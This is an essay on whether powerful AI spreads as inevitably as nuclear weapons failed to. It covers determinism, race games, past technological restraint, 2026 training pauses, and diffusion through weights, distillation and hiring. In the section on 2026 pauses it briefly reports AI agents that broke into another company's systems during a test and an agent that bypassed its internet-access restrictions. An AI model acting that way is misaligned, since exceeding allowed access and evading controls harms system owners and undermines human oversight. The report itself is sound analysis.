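# Does Powerful AI Spread on Its Own? The Comparison with Nuclear Proliferation

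## What is being compared, and what "spreading on its own" means

Heads of AI companies, government officials and researchers often compare advanced artificial intelligence (AI) with nuclear weapons. Both technologies have peaceful and violent uses, both could do damage on a very large scale, and both developed during rivalry between great powers. People who want governments to restrict AI are encouraged by the nuclear record, because only nine states have the bomb eighty-one years after Hiroshima. Their opponents answer that AI is software developed by private firms in many countries, and that it will reach everyone whatever governments decide. This is a form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society and policy adapt to it more than they steer it.

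### Who makes the comparison and who rejects it

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said at Davos in January 2026 that selling advanced AI chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", as NDTV's *Jensen Huang Slams Dario Amodei's Nukes To North Korea AI Chip Analogy* reported. He was more guarded in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June, where he likened present models to cars, airplanes or drugs and wrote only that there "may come a time" when the most powerful systems look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials". A later *Foreign Affairs* article from 2026, which Minval carried in Russian, leaves out that condition and has Amodei saying that the most powerful models are already like this. He did not qualify the comparison when discussing rivalry between states, though, and called AI something to build all future strategy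 around, "like nuclear weapons, but potentially even more so".

On 30 June 2026, John Ratcliffe, director of the US Central Intelligence Agency, said it would not be misplaced to call the capabilities of frontier models "akin to digital nuclear weapons" (*Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*). Frontier models are AI models at or near the highest general capability reached so far.

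People who want to develop AI faster also cite nuclear history, and a September 2026 essay in War on the Rocks collects examples. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended acquiring advanced AI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. In February 2025, the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, more often points to the institutions that came afterwards, above all the international nuclear inspectorate. In September 2026 he told the UN Security Council that competing countries had come together before "in the face of a powerful new technology", according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. In a newsletter essay from the summer of 2026, *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons.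 Why AI?*, Ivo Daalder called on governments to start controlling AI immediately, as they do nuclear technology.

Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says comparing GPUs to atomic bombs is stupid* reported in May 2026 that Huang, then chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, rejected the comparison. He argued that a billion people have Nvidia's graphics-processing units (GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models) and that he recommends them to his own family but does not recommend atomic bombs to anyone. Huang also regards US restrictions on chip exports as a failure.

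Other critics accept the danger but doubt that controls would work. Justin Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks*, wrote that export controls on software and data have "historically fared far worse" than controls on physical goods. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, wrote that once developers have built the most advanced models, preventing their spread will be "next to impossible due to the nature of software".

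These people do not fall into two camps. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) called humanity's passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". Five months later, he asked for tighter chip controls and for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. These views are consistent because "inevitable" can mean several things.

### Three separate claims

"AI spreads on its own" runs together three claims.

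The *invention claim* is that somebody will build powerful AI, whoever else abstains. Amodei's "inevitable" is closest to this claim. The usual argument for it is that a company or country that stops will only hand the lead to another. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, disputed this argument before the Security Council on 23 September 2026. "The race is not a law of nature", he said, as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*, adding that it results from choices the companies themselves make.

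The *diffusion claim* is that once somebody has built powerful AI, it soon reaches many others. Diffusion is the spread of a capability, by any route, from those who first had it to others. It is usually called proliferation when the capability is dangerous. A government may want diffusion to be fast. China's president, Xi Jinping, has urged countries to adopt open-source AI and has proposed a shared open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). If Chinese models spread widely, that will be partly because China's government wanted them to.

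The *policy claim* is that no feasible policy changes either pace by much. This depends heavily on what "feasible" means, because a measure can fail either because nobody knows how to carry it out or because the governments that would have to adopt it refuse. Ilaria Mazzocco of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, saw both obstacles when the American and Chinese presidents talked about joint AI safeguards in November 2026. In WFTV's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*, she called the task technically difficult and added that neither country has much reason to limit itself while it doubts that the other will. But a government's refusal to adopt a measure doesn't show that the measure would have no effect. Donald Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that same month that the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence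 and would not allow such a thing, so he presumably thinks that controls would have some effect.

The policy claim is also only about pace, so a person may accept it and still want regulation. Anna August (2026) takes roughly this position in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, arguing that slowing the race may not be possible but oversight is. Some agreements between governments also limit how AI is used without limiting its pace. Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, as the US Treasury secretary recounted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

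A hypothetical case shows how one of the three claims can be true while another is false. Suppose that a certain model needs so many chips that only three firms in the world could train it, and that one of them does. The invention claim is true of this model. If the firm keeps the model on guarded servers and no rival catches up for ten years, the diffusion claim is false. If the firm posts the model online, the diffusion claim becomes true within a day. Even then, the policy claim may be false, because a government with authority over the chips could have delayed the training for years. Ten years of slow spread would not refute the policy claim either, because the rivals may have lacked the money or the interest. The diffusion claim could also be true of a machine that nobody ever builds, since it begins with "once somebody has built it".

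Klyman and Piliero hold this kind of mixed view. They think governments can limit who trains the most advanced models, because few countries make the necessary chips, so they reject the policy claim for building models. They come close to accepting it for their spread, because they see almost no way to contain a model after its release.

### How developers make a frontier model and release it

A frontier model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them. To produce the weights, developers need algorithms, which determine how the program combines the weights with its input; data, mostly enormous quantities of text; and AI chips to do the arithmetic.

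Training starts with random weights. The program takes a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It then compares the prediction with the actual next token and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Over trillions of tokens, the weights come to encode grammar, facts and considerable reasoning skill. Developers then train the model further on tasks and conversations, rewarding good answers and teaching it to refuse dangerous requests.

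The amount of processing, or compute, depends on the size of the model and of the data. For each token the chips do about two operations per weight to make the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out the corrections. A model with N weights that trains on D tokens therefore takes roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary steps of computer arithmetic. With 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens, C comes to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 475 years for this. Ten thousand of them would need seventeen days. That is why developers buy chips by the tens of thousands, and why few organisations can train such a model at all. Most of those that can are companies: by Klyman and Piliero's count, firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two.

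Training a model takes a great deal of work, but the result can fit on a portable drive. At two bytes each, 100 billion weights take up 200 gigabytes. Running the model is also far cheaper than training it. A single server with several AI chips can answer one person's questions, though a company with millions of customers needs many servers.

Developers let people use a model in two main ways. In the first, the company keeps the weights on its own machines and customers send requests over the internet. The company can then choose its customers, watch for misuse, refuse requests and close accounts. Anthropic at first gave its Claude Mythos 5 model only to a limited group of trusted users, so that they could repair weaknesses in their software before attackers found them. In the second, the developer publishes the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own chips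 and alter it, and the developer cannot recall it. Klyman and Piliero point out that users can cheaply remove common safeguards by fine-tuning, which means a short round of extra training on new data. A thief who copies the weights of a closed model gains the same freedom, so Amodei's June proposal would require companies to guard their weights.

### How a state makes a nuclear weapon

A nuclear explosion is a chain reaction. A neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split other nuclei. Only a few materials, called fissile materials, can keep this going fast enough to explode. Weapon builders use two of them, uranium-235 and plutonium-239. A state that wants a usable weapon needs a design, enough fissile material, the engineering to assemble the device, and a means of delivery.

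The general principles of nuclear weapon design have been public since the 1940s. The engineering is demanding, but countries far smaller than the superpowers have managed it. South Africa, for example, built six warheads and later dismantled them. A state also needs aircraft or missiles to deliver the weapons, and supplier countries restrict trade in missiles through the Missile Technology Control Regime.

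Fissile material is the hard part of building a nuclear weapon, because almost none occurs naturally in usable form. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosion. The two are chemically almost identical, so a plant has to separate them by a difference in mass of little more than one per cent. Plants usually use gas centrifuges, each of which raises the share of uranium-235 only slightly, so operators link thousands of them in sequence. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while weapon designers generally want about 90 per cent.

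Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Workers must then extract it from the dangerously radioactive spent fuel, a step called reprocessing. To produce either enriched uranium or plutonium, a state needs large installations, specialised equipment and usually years of work. The Manhattan Project spent most of its budget on the plants that produced these materials, and only a few per cent on the laboratory that designed the bombs.

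Such plants are hard to hide. Klyman and Piliero note that reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists are relatively easy to notice when they cross borders, and that few states have ever been able to enrich or reprocess on an industrial scale. They also see a clear line between civilian and military work, since a country can run power reactors on imported fuel without enriching or reprocessing, and the United States has sought such arrangements with nearly fifty countries. They draw the line too sharply when they say that reprocessing has no peaceful purpose. France reprocesses spent fuel for its power stations, and centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also enrich uranium to weapons grade. A country with a civilian enrichment plant may therefore have *nuclear latency*, the ability to build a weapon soon after deciding to.

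### The treaty, the inspectorate and deterrence

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and the five agree to negotiate towards disarmament. Nearly every country belongs. France and China joined only in 1992, and India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined.

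The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and inspects civilian nuclear activities. It grew out of a 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower proposed sharing the technology with countries that agreed not to use it for weapons. Governments declare what nuclear material they hold and where. Inspectors then measure the material, seal containers, install cameras and look for anything missing. The agency can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but it has no force of its own to stop one.

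Deterrence means preventing an act by making whoever is considering it expect to lose more than they would gain. If an attack would bring a gain G and would provoke, with probability p, a retaliation that inflicts a loss C, a calculating attacker holds back when p × C is greater than G. Nuclear weapons make C enormous. Nuclear states try to keep p high by hiding some of their weapons, often in submarines, so that no first strike can destroy them all. When two rivals can both do this, strategists call it mutual assured destruction. This form of deterrence affects whether states use the weapons they have. It does little to keep other states from acquiring them, and fear of a nuclear-armed neighbour is one of the more common reasons for wanting a bomb.

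## The argument that AI development cannot be slowed

People who say that nobody can slow AI development usually point to competition. Each company or country might be willing to go slower if it could be sure its rivals would too, but none can be sure, so they all race. This argument is a modern form of technological determinism, and the older forms help in judging it.

### Strong and weak determinism

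Strong technological determinism is the view that technology advances along a fixed course at its own pace, and that society's choices do not change its course or its consequences. Weak determinists think that technology pushes society in certain directions and closes off others, but that people still influence which technologies arrive, when they arrive, and what they are used for. Anyone who claims that AI cannot be slowed has to accept the strong view about pace, but does not have to accept it about course or consequences.

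In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner argued that technology develops in a fixed order, so the steam-mill had to come after the hand-mill and nuclear power after electricity. He pointed out that inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, that technology rarely leaps ahead, and that scientists can predict its general direction decades in advance. He attributed this pattern to limits on what people know and what their industries can make. Hero of Alexandria described a steam engine in antiquity, but James Watt and Matthew Boulton still struggled to fit a piston to its cylinder in the eighteenth century. A steam industry wasn't possible until metalworkers could do that routinely. Heilbroner admitted that none of this proved the order was fixed.

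He claimed only that societies which want to develop a technology of production must pass through the same stages. Even if he was right about the order, societies can move through the stages slowly, as the history of penicillin shows. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, as Katja Grace recounts in *Let’s think about slowing down AI* (2022). Bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time.

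Heilbroner recommended what the philosopher William James called "soft determinism" about the social effects of machines. He also raised objections to his own thesis. Some societies invent a great deal and others hardly at all. Rewards steer inventors towards some fields. An invention must also suit the economy it enters. Interchangeable parts failed to catch on in France and England, where government and buyers showed little interest, but succeeded in the United States, where the government backed them and labour was expensive. He concluded that determinism is a problem of a particular period, in which markets and science have unleashed technical change while "the agencies for the control or guidance of technology are still rudimentary". If so, whether AI can be slowed depends partly on which agencies governments create.

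### Dafoe's mechanism

Heilbroner did not explain what would force a reluctant society to keep up. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism that resembles natural selection, which he called military–economic adaptationism. Societies differ in the technologies they adopt and the institutions they build around them. Those whose choices make them richer or better armed conquer their neighbours, outsell them or frighten them into imitation. Eventually every surviving society has the advantageous technologies, including societies whose people never wanted them, and this can happen even if nobody believes in progress.

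The main limit Dafoe places on his argument is scale. Over centuries and across the whole world, competition eliminates those who refuse a decisive technology, and determinists tend to be right about the broad outline. Politics, accident and taste have much more influence over ten years in one country. The mechanism also requires real rivals, a technology that adds strength, and penalties that arrive before those who fall behind can catch up.

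Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns met few of these conditions. The shogunate tightly restricted firearms for about 250 years. It had ended the country's civil wars and faced no serious invader, so the policy had few drawbacks. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan rearmed within a generation.

A government that considers slowing AI development is usually thinking of months or a few years, and military competition seldom eliminates a state that quickly. A company, however, can lose its customers and investors within a quarter. Dafoe's mechanism therefore gives more reason to expect racing among firms than among states, although governments can change the rules under which firms compete.

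### The premises of the argument

Set out in full, the argument for an unstoppable race runs:

1. Powerful AI is technically feasible.
2. It gives whoever holds it a large advantage.
3. Several actors are able to build it.
4. None of them can trust the others to hold back.
5. Therefore somebody will build it, at full speed.

Few researchers would now dispute the first premise for systems that outdo experts in particular subjects. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in his newsletter issue *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The premise is more doubtful for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, that does what its makers want. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland doubts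 that developers are only a year or two from knowing how to build that. A defender of the argument can answer that an uncontrollable superintelligence might still be feasible, but that answer makes the second premise harder to defend.

A machine that its makers cannot control gives them no advantage. Grace puts it in a class with devices that nobody builds because they are useless or worse. If a certain AI system would probably kill everyone, she argues, no deep economic force pulls anybody towards it, and people would build it only by mistake. The reply is that people do make this sort of mistake. The benefits come early and the disaster, if there is one, comes late. Developers who underestimate the danger are also the ones most likely to go ahead. Less capable systems meanwhile earn a great deal of money, so a company can approach the dangerous kind by profitable steps without ever deciding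 to build it. I find this reply fairly strong, 

though it makes the race depend on misjudgement, which better evidence could correct.

The third premise is true today, but the actors depend on one another. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that the gap would be thirteen to fourteen months if they had no American work to follow. Followers train on the leader's outputs, copy methods that the leader has shown to work, and hire its staff or spy on it. If the leader slows down, they have less to copy. By the same analysis, limits on American companies' computing power would still shrink their lead, but probably not eliminate it. A defender of the argument can fairly answer that followers would eventually reach the same capabilities anyway, and that the estimates describe a period when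 nobody had yet tried a long slowdown.

The usual response to the fourth premise is to propose verification, so that rivals don't have to trust each other. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies disclose what they use their chips for and that independent auditors verify the figures. But auditors need access, and audits of known projects will not satisfy a government that suspects a secret project abroad. Rivals can also hold back without an agreement, when each has its own reasons to do so.

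Even if all four premises are true, they do not imply that AI development must go "at full speed". Grace describes a habit of treating any delay short of forever as no delay, and any regulation that misses one project as worthless. Larsen and Dean estimate that allowing no more than 15 per cent of computing power to go into making models more capable, from January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They call the estimate rough and think a year would probably not be enough to prevent disaster, but nothing in the argument shows that the delay would be zero.

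### Two races with different payoffs

Grace set up a simple model in which the AI race can be a prisoner's dilemma but can also take other forms. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The fourth premise looks decisive because people picture the race this way.

Two players each decide whether to build powerful AI. Building costs 1 unit. If only one builds and the world survives, the builder takes 10 units from the other. If anyone builds, there is a probability p of a disaster that costs both players 10. The expected payoffs are then:

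- if neither builds, 0 each;
- if both build, −1 − 10p each;
- if one builds alone, 9 − 20p for the builder and −10 for the other.

With a 10 per cent chance of disaster, the game looks like this (A's payoff comes first):

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −10, 7 |
| A builds | 7, −10 | −2, −2 |

If B holds back, A gets 7 by building and 0 by not building. If B builds, A loses 2 by building and 10 by not building. So A builds either way, and B does too for the same reason. Each loses 2, when both could have had 0 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the determinist is right about what players will do in it if they don't coordinate.

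Grace's own example uses a 50 per cent chance of disaster:

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| A builds | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Now A does best to hold back if B holds back, and to build if B builds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. The game has two stable outcomes, one where both players hold back and one where both build. The first is better, and neither player has a reason to leave it.

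With these payoffs, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when p is below 45 per cent and a stag hunt when p is between 45 and 90 per cent. Above 90 per cent, nobody has a reason to build. Which game players think they are in therefore depends on how likely they think disaster is, relative to what winning is worth.

The 45 per cent figure comes from treating extinction as no worse than losing the race, which few people would accept. If disaster counts as a loss of 100 units and everything else stays the same, the game becomes a stag hunt at a risk of about 8 per cent. Grace reports that the median machine-learning researcher in a survey put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 per cent. That estimate is close to the threshold, so reasonable people could disagree about which game they are in.

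Even in a stag hunt, both players can end up building. Suppose A thinks B will build with probability q. In Grace's version, A does better by building whenever q is greater than 2 − 0.9/p, where p is the chance of disaster. If p is 50 per cent, the threshold is 20 per cent, so A needs to be more than 80 per cent confident that B will hold back before doing the same. If p is 70 per cent, the threshold rises to about 71 per cent, and A can hold back even if B is more likely than not to build. Both players can also end up building when only one of them thinks disaster is unlikely. If that player is B, B builds whatever A does, and A, who puts the chance of disaster at 50 per cent, builds too, since −6 is better than −10.

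Payoffs can also change. In the first table, a penalty of more than 8 units for building would make holding back the better choice whatever the other player did. Grace also built a richer model in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed. In one setting, the opponent is racing at full speed and unsafe AI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, yet the best strategy is to put all effort into safety, because half of that work also makes the opponent's AI safer. She thinks these models are probably not very good, but because the answer changes with the inputs, racing is not automatically the rational response to a rival.

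### Technologies that people held back

If competition always drove technology forward at full speed, people would rarely have left valuable technologies alone. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, gathered many apparent examples of them doing so in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), and Grace lists others. Three cases outside the nuclear field test different parts of the argument.

In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Researchers largely complied. A conference at Asilomar in California the next year replaced the moratorium with graded safety rules and a ban on the riskiest experiments. The field was small, its members knew one another, and most of their money came from public funders who could withdraw it. There was hardly any biotechnology industry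 to object. The pause was short, and regulators relaxed the rules as scientists gained experience.

Heritable changes to human genes have stayed off limits for longer. Grace notes that countries with quite different cultures barely pursue human cloning or genetic modification, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to abstain. When a scientist in China edited the genes of embryos that were later born, a Chinese court imprisoned him. Law and moral revulsion are the main reasons for this restraint, but the slow payoff also helped, since a government that wanted more intelligent citizens would have to wait twenty years for them.

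Biological weapons are the hardest test of restraint because rival superpowers were involved. The United States renounced them in 1969, and a treaty banning them opened for signature in 1972. American officials thought that biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, and they did not want to show poorer countries a cheap way to kill large numbers of people. The Soviet Union signed the treaty, which had no inspectors, and then secretly expanded its programme. The United States still kept to its renunciation, but anyone who doubts that rivals will keep their promises can fairly cite this case.

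One objection is that none of these technologies offered as much as AI does. This is largely true of gene editing, and of recombinant DNA in the 1970s, if one counts only the advantage available at the time. But advantage is partly a matter of judgement, and Washington and Moscow reached opposite conclusions about the value of the same germ weapons. Maas also warns that once a state has abandoned a technology out of caution, observers assume it would never have worked. Some sacrifices were also clearly large. Grace cites a US ban, lasting from the 1970s to the 2000s, on human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year.

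These lists cannot show how common restraint is. Maas has about 160 candidate cases and says that many need much more analysis. Some of the explanations look doubtful. For example, he attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who thought petrol engines more masculine, but poor batteries surely mattered. Also, no one has counted the comparable technologies that went ahead. Maas thinks AI lacks several features that made restraint easier, such as long development with an uncertain payoff and nothing to sell in the meantime, control by a single institution, and strong public aversion. The cases refute the claim that valuable technologies always advance as fast as they can, but they are much weaker evidence that people could hold back AI for decades.

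### The pauses of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. With this change, Anthropic made the argument's fourth premise part of its policy.

Two AI companies did pause parts of their training over the summer. In July, an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, called attention to the speed of AI development. In August, after its agents had broken into another company's systems during a test, OpenAI halted part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had suspended its riskier training environments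 for several weeks. M.G. Siegler, in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026), compared the mood to a motor race under a yellow flag, but noted that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on pace, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. Later that month, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after an agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. By late November, OpenAI had released a new flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

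Anthropic then postponed the start of training for its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports Amodei's statement that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted stronger safeguards first. Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after its shares began trading, when new investors had strong reasons to want speed. But smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected it to make up some of the lost time.

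The leading companies did not go at full speed in 2026, and Anthropic slowed down without a promise that its rivals would do the same. But the pauses lasted weeks, most followed a scare, and all left the companies free to resume when they chose. It is unclear how much they will delay the next generation of models. A determinist could accept all of this and still predict that no company will give up a lead for long.

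Amodei himself holds something close to that position. In a second essay, on 30 November, quoted by Lifland, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He does want Congress to require a slower pace at home, because voluntary steps by single companies are not enough. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) lists among his proposals a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would design their own successors. In game-theoretic terms, he wants a law to change the payoffs among American firms, but he thinks democracies must not lose the contest with China.

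Lifland thinks the danger is greater and recommends a different policy. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then wants governments to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the American lead allowed, as a careful player would in a stag hunt. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the American lead. If he is right, ChinaTalk's finding that the United States could slow down somewhat without losing its lead is useful but does not remove the need for an agreement.

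Any agreement to slow AI development would need a measure of speed. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text, with lower scores being better. Companies would agree not to go below a certain score until they could monitor their models well enough. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, gives scores of 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for the newest models. Standard perplexity cannot fall below 1, so these figures must be on some other scale. More seriously, as Pachocki concedes, better reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its score, so a company could keep to the limit and go on racing.

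The largest obstacle is political. Trump's November statement against controls on superintelligence closed off the most direct route to a treaty for now. His administration has not been entirely consistent, since Siegler mentions a White House plan to vet frontier models before wide release, which would slow them in practice. Trump's refusal makes a slowdown less likely, but a later president could reverse it.

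### Whether belief in inevitability brings itself about

If enough people believe that nobody can stop AI, they may act in ways that make it true. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player builds regardless of what they expect the other to do, but in the stag hunt the choice depends on that expectation. Two stag hunt players who both think disaster has a 50 per cent chance will hold back if each is confident that the other will too, and will build if each thinks the other is more than 20 per cent likely to build. A commentator who persuades both of them that the race is inevitable therefore helps to start it.

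There is some evidence that governments talk this way. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) cites a study by Bareis and Katzenbach of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, in which all four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach describe a "lock-in" in which a government announces an AI future and invests in it, then needs returns on that investment, and its officials come under pressure to deliver what they promised. Dotson (2015) connects this kind of thinking to earlier scholarship on the antidemocratic slant of technological determinism, which leaves voters little to decide because it treats the outcome as already fixed.

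Oldenburg and Papyshev go further and argue that the main camps in the AI debate all narrow the options by treating the future as fixed. Their evidence is thin, because they analysed one text from each of three camps, which can show how people write but not what governments did as a result. One of the texts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international response to halt or strictly regulate AI development, and so presumably thinks a halt is possible.

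In the second table, a player who holds back while the other builds loses 10, the worst possible result, so it doesn't follow that everyone should simply stop believing in the race. Trusting a rival to hold back helps only if the rival does hold back, so a government that wants to escape a stag hunt needs a way to find out what the other side is doing.

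## How AI capabilities pass from the first developer to others

Even if every leading developer slowed down, the capabilities they already have could reach other companies, governments and individuals. Another developer may work out the same methods, read about them, hire someone who knows them, or wait until training gets cheap enough. People can also download the first developer's model, steal it, train their own model on its answers, or pay to use it. These routes differ in what the recipient gets and who can block them.

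### Ideas and the people who carry them

When a leading developer releases a new AI capability, its rivals learn that the capability is possible, even if the developer doesn't reveal how to build it. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before answering, without publishing its training method. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on unusual machine-learning tasks, calls R1 the first capable open model of this kind, though it did not fully catch up.

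In independent rediscovery, a follower learns from the first developer only that the effort is likely to be worthwhile. It still needs good researchers, data and chips, and has to find the method itself. A government cannot stop two people from having the same idea, so to block this route it has to restrict something else the follower needs, such as chips.

Published research can reveal much about how to build a model. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019, it described the model's architecture, data and algorithms. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that OpenAI's 2023 publication on GPT-4 included almost none of this. Developers can stop publishing these details, and the leading ones largely have, partly to protect their business.

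Pilz and colleagues think that, with less research being published, improvements in efficiency spread mainly through employees who switch companies. Someone who helped train a frontier model knows which methods worked and which expensive ones failed, and much of that is never published. The new employer still has to supply the chips and the money. The old employer can offer higher pay to keep people and insist on confidentiality, but California, where several leading AI companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar people from joining a competitor.

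### Copies of the weights

Someone who obtains a model's weights can run it without knowing how the developer trained it, as long as they have the chips and enough skill to set it up. The chips for the largest models are expensive. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese report on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, describes Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as too big for people to realistically run on their own machines. People can rent servers to run it instead.

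The developer decides whether to publish a model's weights, and it cannot take them back once they are published. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, lists benefits of publishing weights, including private use that sends no data to the developer and safety research that requires access to the weights.

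Whether this route stays open depends a good deal on the business plans of a few companies. According to @IT, RedMonk found that the delay between announcing a model and publishing its weights has grown overall, and the reasons for it have shifted from safety reviews to commercial ones. Meta, which used to publish the weights of its Llama models, kept its newer Muse Spark closed. The supply of open models could therefore shrink even if no government bans them.

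A thief who copies the weights of a closed model does not get the training data or the skill to build the next version. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND identified 38 kinds of attack that could be used to steal weights. They proposed five levels of security, the lowest meant to stop amateurs and the highest to stop the most capable states. They concluded that protecting weights from those states would take much more investment over several years. A company can probably keep out ordinary criminals alone, but it may need its government's help against a foreign intelligence service.

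A stolen model doesn't necessarily spread widely. A government that steals a valuable model has good reasons to keep it to itself, and it will have to steal again when the model becomes outdated. But if a thief posts the weights online, anyone can download them, as with an open-weight release, but without the developer's consent.

### Paid access and distillation

Most people use frontier models through the developer's own service, which requires only an account and some money. This is the fastest route, because millions of people can start using a model on the day it comes out. It is also the easiest to reverse, since the provider keeps the weights.

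Paid access also makes distillation possible. A developer asks a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A rival that does it without permission gains some of the stronger model's abilities, but still needs a reasonably good model to start from, chips for training and a large number of answers.

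In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of distilling Claude by exchanging more than 16 million messages with it through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. @IT reports that the White House stepped up its own accusations in late July, within a week of Kimi K3's appearance. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and outsiders can do little to check how much those companies gained.

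Providers can look for suspicious patterns of use and close the accounts responsible. They can't prevent distillation completely, because an answer that is useful to a customer is also useful for training. Their legal options are also limited. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers a model's weights, so providers accuse distillers of breaking their terms of service instead.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be about twice as far behind if they had no American work to follow. This rough estimate combines the effects of distillation, copied methods, hiring and spying, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

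### How long a small budget has to wait

A follower can also wait for the price to fall, as chips improve and researchers find ways to get the same results with less computing. Pilz and colleagues report that training a program to classify images from ImageNet, a standard collection, with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. These examples imply that the price fell nearly fourfold a year in the first case and a little over threefold a year in the second.

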